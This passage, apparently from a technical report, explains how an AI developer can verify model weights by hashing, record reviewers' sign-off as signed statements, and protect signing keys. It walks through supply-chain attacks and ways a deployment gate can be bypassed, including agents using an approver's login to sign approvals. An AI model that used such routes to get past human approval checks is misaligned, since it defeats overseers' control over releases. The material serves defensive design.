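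|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash in a separate pass afterward | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% at both sizes, because the processor hashes each piece while it would otherwise be waiting for the next. A separate pass added 7.0% at 14 GB and 53.4%, or almost 20 minutes, at 140 GB. Kliukovkin attributes the jump to the server's memory. After a 14 GB download, the files are still in memory and can be hashed from there. A 140 GB model doesn't fit, so the server has to read all of it back from disk. He also tested 2 GB files but draws no conclusions from them, because the downloads took only seconds and their times varied by more than the time hashing added.

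The 20 minutes therefore reflect the disk's speed more than SHA-256's. Reading 140 GB in 1,186 seconds is 118 MB per second, close to the disk's limit. The 14 GB result is a better measure of hashing speed. It took about 13 extra seconds, which implies roughly 1 GB per second.

The "under 0.1%" result would probably not hold with much faster storage and networks, which a large developer may have. Kliukovkin's server downloaded the large model at only 63 MB per second, so hashing could easily keep up. If a serving machine could fetch release 7 at 10 GB per second, the download would take 14 seconds, but a single hash running at 1 GB per second would take 140. The developer would then have to spread the hashing over several processor cores or accept a slower start.

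His measurements cover hashing but not the signature check, which takes the same time for a model of any size, though it may involve calls to outside services.

### Sequential, parallel and tree hashing

SHA-256 is sequential. It cuts a file into 64-byte blocks m₁, m₂, …, starts from a fixed value h₀, and computes

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

where f is a compression function that mixes the previous value with the next block to give a new 32-byte value. The last value is the file's digest. Each step needs the result of the step before it, so several cores can't share the work on one file. For the same reason, a program that fetches different parts of a file at once has to put them in order before it can hash them.

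The simplest remedy is to hash different files at the same time. Release 7 has 28 weight files of 5 GB each, so 28 cores, each hashing 1 GB per second, would finish in about five seconds if the storage could keep up. The OMS library can also split large files into 1 GB shards, hash these in parallel and list a digest for each. Release 7's manifest would then have 144 entries instead of 32. The longer manifest is a minor drawback, and its digests make it possible to locate any damage to within 1 GB.

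The signer and the verifier have to split the files the same way. A manifest of shards doesn't match a manifest of whole files even when the files are identical, so a mismatch in settings looks like tampering. The library can read the settings from the signature, which should prevent most of these false alarms.

A Merkle tree takes the division further. The program cuts the data into small blocks and hashes each one independently. It then hashes the digests in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one digest, the root, remains. With four blocks, the root is

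H(H(H(m₁) ‖ H(m₂)) ‖ H(H(m₃) ‖ H(m₄)))

Different processors can hash the blocks on one level at the same time. Updates also take little computation. Cutting 140 GB into blocks of 8,192 bytes gives a tree with about 17 million blocks but only about 25 levels, so after one block changes, the program recomputes only one digest on each level. The OMS root digest is like a very flat version of this tree, with all the files directly below the root.

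BLAKE3, one of the library's alternatives to SHA-256, has a tree structure built into the algorithm, so it can use many cores on a single file. The library therefore ignores the shard setting when an engineer selects BLAKE3.

A hash tree built with SHA-256 gives a different digest from plain SHA-256 on the same data. A gate that switches from one to the other can't use its old approvals unless they record both digests.

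### Hashing on the GPU

Servers usually run large models on graphics processors (GPUs), whose thousands of small computing units suit tree hashing well. Hashing on the GPU also has a security benefit, because if the main processor checks a file and then copies it to the GPU, someone with enough access might change the data in between. Some systems now move weights directly from storage to GPU memory, bypassing the main processor.

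Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, built a system that hashes a model once it is in GPU memory. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, gives each block to its own thread, and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. The main difficulty is that PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, scatters a model's layers across the GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways around this:

- Copying all the layers into one continuous stretch of memory before hashing them. This doubles the memory that the model needs.
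- Building a separate tree for each layer. This gives a digest per layer, which helps if fine-tuning has changed only some of them, but it was usually the slowest method.
- Leaving the layers in place and giving the threads a table of addresses. This was the fastest in most tests, and for the largest model it needed only 54 MB of extra memory.

The speedup depends on the hash function. Hashing in place on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the baseline, which was Sigstore's ordinary hashing on a 64-core AMD CPU. The 269-fold speedup was for SHA-3, which is slow on a CPU. For SHA-256, the OMS default, the best speedup on that GPU was about 30-fold, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. An NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, reached 52-fold with the largest model.

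The baseline was also fairly easy to beat. It computed one sequential hash over the data, so most of the 64 cores were idle. Hashing shards in parallel on the CPU would probably have narrowed the gap.

Gan and Ghodsi also tested lattice hashing, which adds the blocks' digests together instead of pairing them in a tree:

L = h(m₁) + h(m₂) + … + h(mₖ) mod q

Because the order of addition does not matter, the program can add each layer's digest as soon as it is ready. It includes each block's position in the hash so that nobody can rearrange the blocks unnoticed. This method was 5 to 500 times as fast as the same method on a CPU.

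It is uncertain how far these results apply to a model like release 7. The largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and took up 8.6 GB, about a sixteenth of the size of release 7. It fits on one GPU, while release 7 would need several. Serving programs commonly split individual layers between GPUs, so the layout in memory, and therefore the digest, could depend on how many GPUs a machine has. The approval would then need a digest for each layout. The tests produced identical digests on four types of GPU, but always with the whole model on one GPU. The tests of loading data directly from storage ran in a compatibility mode, in which the data still passes through the main processor's memory.

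Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs aim at larger models. They wrote SHA-256 and SHA-384 programs for Intel's GPUs. When a model exceeds the GPU's memory, their design loads one chunk at a time, hashes it, frees the space, and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes. They also want to run the check inside a hardware-protected environment that includes the GPU, but this depends on Intel's TDX Connect, which they describe as forthcoming.

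The paper claims that its method cuts the time to verify a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but it gives no measurements to support this. Its section on performance results is empty, and it names no CPU as a baseline. Its estimates are also hard to reconcile. It estimates that SHA-256 on a CPU takes several minutes for 100 GB, but elsewhere it allows 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. It also claims a latency of under a millisecond per gigabyte. This could hold only for data already on the GPU, because moving a gigabyte there from main memory takes about 31 milliseconds by the paper's own figure for the connection.

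For most gates, hashing on the CPU during the download is the better-tested choice, and it adds almost no time unless the network is very fast. GPU hashing becomes more attractive if the weights bypass the CPU or if the developer wants to recheck a model while it is running.

Computing the hash on a GPU doesn't by itself close the gap between checking a file and using it. In Spoczynski and Melara's abridged sample code, the loader reads a model file to hash it, then opens the same path again to load the model into ordinary memory. Anyone who can replace the file between the two reads can get the loader to load a different model from the one it hashed. A safe loader has to hash the same copy of the bytes that it then runs.

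## Writing the sign-off as a signed statement

Once a developer has fixed the exact files of release 7, the invented chat model, its reviewers need to record what they decided about those files. Signing the manifest alone would prove only who signed which files. The training system might sign the same manifest to show where the files came from, and the model store might sign it when the files arrive. A gate that accepted any valid signature would treat all of these signatures as approvals.

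SLSA's *Software attestations* explains that a signature made directly on a file carries a single bit of information, and the signer and verifier have to agree separately on whether it means, for example, "we made this" or "this is fit for use". Each further meaning requires another set of keys. A developer that distinguished research, employee and public use would need three keys for every reviewer, and still couldn't express an expiry date. An attestation includes the meaning in the signed text, so a reviewer can use one key to sign many different statements.

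### Three kinds of claim

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, distinguishes three kinds of claim about a model. An integrity claim ties the model to a digest. A provenance claim records the process and inputs used to make the model. A property claim records a property of the model, such as a benchmark score. Each claim identifies the party making it, because a verifier has to decide whether to trust that party before relying on the claim's content.

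In the invented example, the training system could sign an integrity claim for digest 9c41… and a provenance claim that lists the code and data used to produce the model. The evaluation team could sign a property claim that the model with this digest refused 98% of a set of dangerous requests.

An approval is closest to a property claim, but it is less reproducible than a test score because careful reviewers can read the same report and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. It also depends on where the model will run, and the reviewers may change their minds. An approval therefore has to include details that a test score can omit, such as the permitted use and an end date.

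The Coalition recommends that the user of a model choose whose claims to believe, and trust a claimant less after a false claim. This works well between companies, since a customer can drop a supplier. It works less well within a single developer, where the false claim might come from a colleague and the developer discovers it only after the model has been answering users. Requiring a second approver reduces the chance that one false sign-off causes harm.

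The Coalition also describes three maturity levels. At level 1, a signature binds a model's bytes to its maker. At level 2, signatures also link the model to its dependencies, such as the base model it came from. Level 3 adds structured attestations and automated policy checks, which an enforceable sign-off needs. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has shipped every model in its NGC catalogue with an OMS signature, which by itself amounts to level 1.

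A developer doesn't have to reach these levels in order. Tracing a large model's full history is difficult, but a gate can check an approval for digest 9c41… without any information about the training data. A developer that completed its lineage records first could wait years before enforcing any of its reviewers' decisions.

### What the statement contains

The in-toto statement, which OMS already uses for manifests, suits all of these claims. Each statement has a subject, a predicate, and a predicate type, which identifies the kind of claim. A gate needs the predicate type to distinguish an approval from a test result signed with the same key.

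Under the in-toto parsing rules that SLSA follows, a verifier must ignore any field it doesn't recognize, which lets a format grow without breaking older software. But if the developer later adds a "maximum context length" field to its approvals, gates with older software will ignore it and admit the model with any context length.

Under SLSA's guideline for extension fields, ignoring a field should not turn a refusal into an acceptance. A field that adds a restriction would violate this guideline, so the developer should give the changed format a new predicate type, such as version 2 instead of version 1. Older gates then refuse the approval until someone updates them, which is inconvenient but safe.

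### Provenance and build levels

SLSA defines the most widely known provenance predicate. Version 1.2, announced in November (SLSA, 2025), added a track for how people write, review and manage source code. A separate build track grades how much a verifier can trust the record of an artifact's build.

A provenance record has two main parts. The build definition includes the type of build, the user-supplied parameters and the inputs. The run details identify the platform and can include the start and finish times. For release 7, the inputs would be the training code, the datasets and any earlier checkpoint. The verifier must accept only specific pairs of signer and platform, so that it rejects a record of a run on the main training platform if the record is signed with a research cluster's key.

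| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A provenance record, which may be unsigned and incomplete | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong source |
| L2 | A hosted platform that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A platform that isolates runs from one another and keeps its signing key away from the code it runs | Tampering during the build |

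According to SLSA, L2 should deter hurried employees who could lose their jobs, because forging a record at that level takes a deliberate attack, though it may be an easy one. At L3, a malicious insider or an outsider with stolen credentials would have to exploit a vulnerability in the platform to forge a record.

An SLSA level covers only one build. If the developer made release 7 by fine-tuning a base model, L3 provenance for the fine-tuning run gives no assurance about the base model's training. SLSA defines levels this way so that a project can improve its own builds without waiting for all its suppliers.

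### Why training fits the higher levels badly

SLSA treats a build as a job that a platform starts from a definition, runs in isolation and then describes. Training often departs from this because engineers may intervene during a run. This matters even at L1, which requires a process consistent enough for others to know what a correct build looks like.

L3 requires keeping the signing key away from the training code, which can be done by having a separate service hold the key. It also requires isolating the training run, which is harder because a run may last for weeks on thousands of machines and save its checkpoints to storage that other jobs can write to. If engineers can log in to those machines, the platform's record may not include everything they did.

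A developer could treat each stretch of training between two saved checkpoints as a separate build. Its inputs would be the earlier checkpoint, the code and the next portion of data, and its output would be the later checkpoint. Each intervention would then start a new build with its own record. The history would be easier to follow, but release 7 might have dozens of provenance records, and a verifier would need all of them to trace the release back to the start of training.

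SLSA's first draft also had a level 4, which required complete and fixed inputs and reproducible builds. Some of these requirements may return in a future L4. A reproducible build gives identical bytes each time, so a second platform can confirm the first platform's record by repeating the build. For a large model, the second platform would have to repeat the entire training run, and the weights would probably still differ, because GPUs often add numbers in a varying order and rounding makes the result depend on that order. Even for ordinary closed-source software, maintaining several independent build systems is likely to be prohibitively expensive for a company, according to SLSA.

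Quantization is a much better candidate for L3 because it is usually short and scripted, and with some care a developer can make it produce the same bytes each time.

### Linking the steps of a model's life

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a way to connect the records of data processing, training, evaluation and deployment. A program running alongside each pipeline hashes all of the pipeline's inputs and outputs. The pipeline runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that supports remote attestation. When a step ends, the program signs a record of it with a key generated inside that environment.

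Each record includes the digest of the record for every input. With one input per step, the structure is

rₙ = (inputs, outputs, environment, H(aₙ₋₁))

aₙ = (rₙ, Sign(kₙ, rₙ))

where aₙ is the signed record of step n, H is a hash function and kₙ is that step's key. If someone later rewrites the data-processing record, its digest no longer matches the one inside the training record. An append-only log keeps the records along with the expected digests of the artifacts. A verifier checks the signatures and digests, then the evidence about the hardware and software, and then follows the chain back as far as its policy requires.

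The most useful link for a sign-off is between evaluation and deployment. If the evaluation record lists 9c41… as its input, reviewers can confirm that the evaluators tested release 7, not candidate 3.

There is little evidence that this works at scale. Spoczynski and colleagues tried a prototype on two small fine-tuning tasks, one with BERT and one with a search-ranking model built on base models of roughly two billion parameters. They report that it added less than 8% overhead to training in every test, but they call the tests preliminary and leave fuller benchmarks for later. The prototype relies on a protection built into Intel's CPUs. They acknowledge gaps in the equivalent support for GPUs, where most of a large model's training takes place, and note that older job schedulers often lack the monitoring that Atlas needs.

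Atlas also uses a record format first developed to authenticate photographs and video, so a gate built for in-toto statements would need extra software to read it. Even a complete chain wouldn't show that anyone had read and accepted the evaluation results.

### Summaries of earlier checks

Checking source, provenance and evaluation records for every model each time a job started would be a lot of work for a gate. SLSA's verification summary reduces this work by having a central verifier check all the records against a policy and sign a short statement of the result. The serving machines then check only that statement. A blog post by SLSA (2025) demonstrates this with a program that checks source and build records against one policy and then issues the summary.

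The summary identifies the verifier, the policy and the address from which users should fetch the artifact. It also contains the result, PASSED or FAILED, and the levels that the artifact reached. A serving machine has to:

1. check the signature against keys it already trusts;
2. match the subject's digest to the model;
3. check the predicate type;
4. check that the named verifier is the one whose key made the signature;
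5. compare the address with the one it expects;
6. check that the result is PASSED;
7. check that the summary lists the level it requires.

The list of levels may include a company's own values, provided they don't begin with "SLSA_". A developer could define "PUBLIC_API_APPROVED" and include it in the summary as a sign-off. A partner's cloud could then check the approval without seeing a confidential evaluation report.

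The summary format has no expiry field, and even the time of verification is optional. If the reviewers' approval ends on December 13, a summary issued on December 12 could pass forever unless the gate requires a verification time and rejects summaries older than, say, a day. According to SLSA, a summary also offers no protection if a malicious insider controls the verifier. Serving machines that accept only the verifier's key no longer check for two reviewers' signatures, so whoever controls the verifier can approve a model alone. Checking an approval takes very little computation, so the gate should probably do it directly and rely on summaries only for provenance.

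### The approval for release 7

An approval for release 7 could look like this, with shortened digests and invented values throughout:

```
subject
  release-7               9c41…
predicate type
  example-lab/model-approval/v1
predicate
  evaluation report       6d0f…
  approved use            public API
  environment             public-serving
  required safeguards
    configuration         d27a…
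    container image       3fe8…
  approvers               safety lead, security lead
  issued                  2026-09-14
  expires                 2026-12-13
```

The safety lead and the security lead both sign this statement, which guarantees that they approved the same terms. The in-toto envelope can hold several signatures, according to documentation from Xygeni, a software security company. If each lead signed a separate statement, the gate would have to compare the two, since one lead might have approved employee use and the other public use.

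An auditor can use the approvers field to see the role in which each person signed. The gate should ignore this field and identify the approvers from their signatures, because anyone can type "safety lead" into a file.

The statement lists the model as its only subject and puts the digests of the signed configuration and the container image in the predicate, so the approval applies to release 7 only if the configuration and image also match. A statement can have several subjects, but if all three were subjects, a gate that accepted a match with any one of them would admit the approved container with a different model inside.

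The report digest identifies the exact evaluation report the reviewers accepted, so nobody can change the report afterwards without detection. The digest doesn't establish that the report is about release 7. To establish that, the evaluators should sign their own statement when they run the tests, with 9c41… as its subject and the report's digest in its predicate.

An expiry date forces the reviewers to look at the model again, and limits the harm if a later withdrawal of the approval fails to reach some machines. The 90-day period is arbitrary. A shorter period means more signing, and tired reviewers may renew approvals without reading anything, while a longer one leaves more old approvals in effect.

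### The matching policy

The invented developer has three approver roles, the safety lead, the security lead and the legal lead, and requires two of them. None of the three reports to the team that launches products. The policy for starting a job is then:

```
admit(job, approval, evaluation, now):
  rules = the gate's own settings for job.service_identity

  signers = listed approvers with a valid signature on approval
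  require signers include at least 2 different people
  require signers cover at least 2 of {safety, security, legal}

  require approval.type          == "example-lab/model-approval/v1"
  require approval.subject       == job.model_digest
  require approval.use           == rules.use
  require approval.environment   == rules.environment
  require approval.configuration == job.configuration_digest
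  require approval.container     == job.container_digest
  require approval.issued        >= rules.oldest_issue_date
  require approval.issued        <= now
  require approval.expires       >  now

  require evaluation has a valid signature from the evaluators
  require evaluation.type        == "example-lab/model-evaluation/v1"
  require evaluation.subject     == job.model_digest
  require evaluation.report      == approval.evaluation_report

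  start the job
```

The job doesn't start if a requirement fails or the gate can't complete a check. The gate counts people as well as roles because one executive may temporarily hold two positions. A data-path check still has to confirm the model's digest as the model loads.

Requiring two of three roles to sign means that a release doesn't have to wait when one person is ill or travelling, but it also means that the security lead and the legal lead can approve a model over the safety lead's objection. A developer that finds this unacceptable could require the safety lead plus either of the others, but releases would then halt whenever the safety lead is away without a deputy.

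The gate also can't distinguish an approver who refused from one who never looked, because neither leaves a signature. It is safer to base admission only on statements that have to be present than to let a signed refusal block the model, because anyone who wanted the launch could withhold the refusal from the gate. The gate would then receive only two valid approvals. If one person's objection should be decisive, the policy should require that person's signature.

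### Old approvals and approvals for other uses

Every approval that the reviewers sign remains a valid signed document, and someone may present it for a purpose they didn't intend. SLSA's *Source* page deals with the same problem for source code. For each field, it names the substitution that the check prevents, such as passing off code from an experimental branch as the release version. A similar list for the public API might be:

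| What someone tries to start behind the public API | Check that refuses it |
|---|---|
| Candidate 3, with release 7's approval | Model digest |
| Candidate 3, with its own approval for internal testing | Use and environment |
| Release 7, with a research configuration that turns off the classifiers | Configuration digest |
| Release 6 after October 18, when its approval has run out | Expiry |
| Release 6 before October 18 | Oldest issue date |

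Suppose candidate 3 has an approval for internal testing, and an engineer pastes its path into the public API's deployment file. The signatures are genuine, the digest matches and the approval is current, but the gate rejects the job because the approval is for the research environment and the public API's settings require "public-serving".

This works only if the expected value comes from the gate's own settings for that service identity. If the deployment file set the expected environment instead, the engineer could write "research" there, and the gate would find a match and start the job.

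An older release is harder to stop because the reviewers did approve it for the public. Suppose they approved release 6 on July 20 for 90 days and release 7 on September 14. For the next 34 days, both have valid approvals for the same use and environment. If the developer replaced release 6 because users had found a way around its refusals, anyone who can edit the deployment file can bring the weakness back.

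The oldest issue date closes this gap. When release 7 goes live, the developer sets the date for the public API to September 14, and the gate then refuses release 6. Moving the date earlier readmits old models, so changing it should require a second person's agreement. The gate also needs a reliable clock, because an attacker who can turn it back can make an expired approval valid again.

This is a drawback when a new release fails, because engineers often want the previous version back within minutes. The reviewers can prepare by signing a fresh approval for release 6, valid for perhaps two weeks, on the day they sign the one for release 7. If they replaced release 6 for safety reasons, they don't sign a fresh approval for it, and the engineers have to repair release 7 or take the service offline.

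### Whether a standard format for approval exists

No published standard seems to define a predicate for a person's decision that a developer may use a model for a stated purpose. The closest formats concern code review. A worked example by SLSA (2023) includes a "human-review" predicate for a source change, and SLSA's current version has a standard label for source code that two trusted people have reviewed. Neither has a field for an approved use or required safeguards.

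Common tools don't have a built-in predicate type for the sign-off either. Red Hat's *Provenance and attestations* lists predicate types built into cosign, a widely used signing program, for records such as provenance, component inventories and vulnerability scans. The software governance project autogov defined a custom predicate for human review of source code.

A developer can do the same for models. SLSA recommends inventing a predicate when none fits, and in-toto has a process for proposing new ones to its maintainers. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a model's producer can also add predicates to the OMS statement, for instance to include a model card. An approval is better as a separate statement. Reviewers decide after the training system has signed the files, so adding their decision to the manifest would mean signing it again.

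A private approval format does little harm inside one company, since the same developer writes the approvals and the gate. It becomes a burden when a partner's cloud serves the model, because the partner's gate has to interpret every field as the developer intended. Until a standard exists, the developer would have to either give the partner its policy code along with its approvals, or send a verification summary and accept the risks of relying on one verifier.

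## Deciding who may sign, and protecting the signatures

The policy for release 7, the invented chat model, requires signatures from two of three listed approvers. The developer also has to decide how the gate will connect each signing key to a person, and how to keep everyone else from using the key.

The simplest arrangement is to give every approver a long-lived private key and install the matching public keys on the gate. But people lose keys or leave copies on old laptops, and a thief can use a copied key for as long as the gate accepts it. Sigstore, the project behind the OMS library, lets approvers use a new key for each signature and identifies them by their login.

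### How Sigstore signs an approval

Suppose the safety lead has read the evaluation report and wants to sign the approval for release 7. Sigstore's *Threat Model* and Sigstore's *Security model* describe these steps:

1. The safety lead's signing program generates a new key pair in memory.
2. The safety lead logs in through an identity provider, such as Google. Using a common login standard called OpenID Connect, the provider returns an identity token, a short signed statement of who has logged in.
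3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the safety lead's identity for about ten minutes. It also publishes the certificate in a log.
4. The program signs the approval with the private key, which never reaches the disk.
5. The program sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. A transparency log accepts new entries, but nobody can change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. Rekor returns a signed timestamp.

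When the gate later receives the approval, it checks that Fulcio issued and logged the certificate, that the certificate contains an identity and identity provider on the gate's list, and that the signature matches the approval. The certificate has expired by then, so the gate uses Rekor's timestamp to confirm that the safety lead signed in time:

certificate start ≤ log time ≤ certificate end

If the certificate was valid from 10:00 to 10:10 on September 14 and Rekor recorded the signature at 10:04, the approval still passes in October. A thief who recovers the private key at 10:30 can't use it, because Rekor would record a time outside the ten minutes.

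The gate now depends on several services. Anyone who controls Fulcio can issue a certificate in any approver's name, and anyone who controls the identity provider can log in as any approver. Stealing one approver's account is easier than taking over either service. Sigstore guarantees only that the signer logged in, so it recommends two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, on every account that signs. Sigstore can't check for this through OpenID Connect, so the developer has to enforce it in its own login system.

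### Pinning the identity

Anyone with a Google account can obtain a valid Sigstore signature, so the gate has to specify in advance both the signer identity it accepts and the identity provider that must verify it. If it specified only the safety lead's email address, an attacker could look for another provider that lets people claim addresses they don't own.

A pin can also fail when someone else takes over the name it relies on. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, lets a maintainer specify which repository on GitHub, a code-hosting service, may publish a package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains that npm recorded the repository's name but didn't check the permanent numeric ID that GitHub also puts in its tokens. If the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, anyone could register the old name and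 publish new versions of the package. Researchers at Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages, though it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw. GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on October 2.

The same mistake can happen with models. If the developer deletes a training project called "chat-training" and another team later creates one with that name, a gate that checks only the name will accept the new project's signatures. A new employee might also inherit a former approver's email address. The gate should pin permanent account IDs where the identity provider supplies them, and the company shouldn't reuse approvers' addresses.

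### Sigstore, hardware keys or a company authority

A developer can also keep long-lived keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign on request but don't release the private key. A USB security key does much the same for one person. The OMS library has supported such devices since version 1.1, as its lead developer, Mihai Maruseac, explains in an OpenSSF podcast. Another option is the company's own certificate authority, an internal service that issues staff and machines certificates that are often valid for months or years.

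| Option | What a thief needs | Offline clusters | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Sigstore | An approver's login or identity token | Work if the proof of logging accompanies the signature | Signers, digests and times, permanently |
| Sigstore run by the developer | The same, or control of the developer's Fulcio | The same | Nothing, unless the developer publishes the log |
| Long-lived key in hardware | The device and its PIN, or control of a computer connected to it | Work with a copy of the public key | Nothing |
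| Company certificate authority | A signer's private key, or control of the authority | Work, but need up-to-date lists of cancelled certificates | Nothing |

A hardware key is hard to copy, but someone who takes over the computer it is plugged into may be able to request signatures, unless the key requires a touch for each one. Recovery from a theft is also harder with long-lived keys. Without a trusted timestamp, the gate can't distinguish an approval made before the theft from one the thief backdated. So when the developer removes the stolen key from the accepted list, the genuine approval for release 7 also stops working, and the approver has to sign again with a new key. Rekor's timestamps avoid this, and a developer could get the same benefit for hardware keys by recording their signatures in its own log.

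A gate without internet access can still check Sigstore signatures. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that the signature file includes the certificate, the timestamp and the proof that the log contains the entry. The gate also needs Sigstore's current root keys, which authenticate Fulcio and Rekor. An isolated cluster that rarely receives updates may keep accepting a service's keys after Sigstore has revoked them. With any of the four options, it will also receive the update late when the developer removes an approver.

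The greatest drawback of public Sigstore for an AI developer is probably disclosure. Its programs publish each artifact's digest, signature and certificate. The digest doesn't reveal a model's name, but when an automated job signs, the entry also includes the job's workflow and code repository, according to Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025). Engineers often name repositories after unreleased projects. Rekor can also store whole attestations, as Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* notes. The attestation for release 7 would include the release's name, permitted use and approval expiry date. Even an entry without these details could suggest that a launch is close if rivals know whose signatures to look for, and the developer can't remove it.

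*Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) also warns that public logs may help attackers, and notes that the public Fulcio accepts only certain identity providers. A company's staff login may not be among them. Both problems are reasons to use a private copy of Sigstore. Any organisation can host one, according to Evertrust, which sells certificate-management software.

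If the developer runs a private copy of the certificate authority and the log, its own administrators control both, so they could issue a false certificate and then rewrite the log to hide it. To make this harder, the developer could send the log's root digest to an outside auditor every hour. The log is a Merkle tree, so altering an old entry changes the root digest. The digest is only 32 bytes and reveals nothing about any model.

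Hardware keys and a private log are probably enough for three approvers who sign a few times a month. Short-lived certificates are more useful for training and evaluation jobs, which may sign many times a day with nobody present to touch a key.

### What model publishers have chosen

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends Sigstore as the default for every machine-learning pipeline. Maruseac describes support for traditional keys as a stopgap for organisations that haven't adopted Sigstore or already have another signing system.

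NVIDIA, the largest known adopter of OMS, uses a private key and a public certificate. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it signs each model just before publication, so the signature doesn't rule out tampering between training and signing. NVIDIA also tells users to download the certificate from NGC, the same service that supplies the models. An attacker who took over NGC could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and only users who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would be likely to notice.

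Kaggle's prototype uses Sigstore with the uploader's Kaggle identity, and access controls determine who may sign for an organisation, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Uploaders don't have to manage keys, which may avoid the low uptake that GPG signing has had on Hugging Face. But the design makes the hub an identity provider, so someone who controlled the hub could sign as any uploader.

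Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that the supply chain for open models has significant risks, such as an attacker replacing a model with malware or a developer training on poisoned data, and that attackers have already exploited some of these risks. They propose that publishers use Sigstore to sign their models and to prove properties of their training datasets.

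Their argument is strongest for public hubs, where a user may know only an uploader's name. Staff at a single developer can usually find out who trained a model, so a signature helps them less unless the servers require it. In July 2026, Kliukovkin found that some producers signed their models, but that signing was still enforced manually when a server downloaded them.

### What the log adds

Suppose an attacker steals two approvers' logins and signs an approval for candidate 3, the untested checkpoint. Without a log, the only copy of the forged approval might be the one the attacker submits to the gate. If the gate requires a log entry, the attacker has to leave a record that the approvers can find and the attacker can't delete.

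The log doesn't stop the attack, though, because Rekor accepts the forged approval like any other entry and the gate then starts the model. Sigstore says that logging helps with monitoring so that a rogue insider can't release models in a company's name, but this works only if someone compares the entries with what the company meant to sign. Purdue University checks that the public log remains append-only, but that check can't show whether the safety lead intended a particular signature. Fulcio doesn't monitor for misuse either, and Sigstore leaves that to identity owners.

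*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study of Sigstore's adopters, found that they valued being able to audit signatures. Six participants mentioned limitations of Sigstore's transparency log, but only one mentioned the burden of monitoring it. That could mean that monitoring is easy, or that few adopters do it.

The invented developer has few approvals, so its log could alert all three approvers whenever one appears under any of their names, preferably through a channel that someone with a stolen login can't access. The gate could also refuse an approval until its log entry is an hour old, giving the approvers time to object and an administrator time to block the stolen accounts. Most approvals are ready well before a launch, so the delay would matter mainly for urgent fixes.

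### Keeping approvers separate from everyone else

In Sigstore's proposed design for model signing, the training job can obtain a certificate in its own name and sign the model when training ends. This makes sense for the manifest and provenance, because the job knows which files it wrote. If the gate accepted the same identity for approvals, any researcher who could start a training job could have that job approve a model. The gate therefore needs a separate list of signers for each type of statement:

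| Statement | Accepted signer | Who must not be able to sign it |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest and provenance | The training system's service account | Researchers, including those who start training runs |
| Evaluation | The evaluators | The training system and the team that wants to launch |
| Approval | The three approvers, each in person | Any service account, the deployer, or an agent |

The person who deploys a model shouldn't sign its approval, even if they are a listed approver. Otherwise, someone with a launch to finish could provide one signature and need only one more from a hurried colleague. The gate can prevent this by refusing any job whose requester signed the approval.

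The login system also needs protection, because a help-desk employee who can reset passwords and second factors could log in as two approvers in turn, and the gate would count two people. Resets of approvers' accounts therefore need to involve a second employee, or the approvers need hardware keys that the help desk can't replace alone.

Automated agents are a harder problem because they often use a person's credentials. If an agent on the safety lead's laptop can read an identity token or use an open login session, it can obtain a certificate in the safety lead's name. The gate can't distinguish a signature made with that certificate from one the safety lead chose to make.

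Agents also make it more likely that an attacker reaches the laptop. Bloom Security estimates from data on dozens of organisations that agents install about 70 software packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, usually without anyone reviewing them. Any of those packages could contain code that steals tokens.

npm has introduced a control that a developer could copy. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes how a project can restrict its automated workflow to placing a new version in a queue. A maintainer then has to approve the version before anyone can install it. Any type of token can add to the queue, according to InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026), but a maintainer has to pass a two-factor challenge to release the package.

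For release 7, an agent could likewise fill in the digests, attach the evaluation report and queue the unsigned approval. The safety lead would then sign it with a touch-operated hardware key on a separate device that runs no agents. A touch proves that someone was present but not that they knew what they were signing, so the device should display the model's digest and the permitted use. npm's procedure apparently lets the author of a change also approve it, so a model gate would still need its two-person rule.

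### Valid signatures on malicious files

An attacker can get a valid signature without stealing an approver's key by corrupting the system that makes the files. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had entered the build system of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and inserted a back door. SolarWinds had signed the altered updates with its certificate and sent them to customers. It later estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed them.

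Short-lived keys don't prevent this. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files on npm under the name of TanStack, a software project, and all of them had valid provenance. SLSA (2026) traces the attack through three weaknesses:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used.
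3. When the release workflow loaded those files, the attacker's code read the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

The provenance contained the correct repository and workflow, so a verifier that pinned both would have accepted the packages. Several reports said the packages had reached SLSA build level L3. SLSA replies that npm's provenance reaches only L2, and that L3's isolation rules, which also cover shared caches, would have blocked the attack. SLSA is defending its own standard, but those rules do address what the attacker did.

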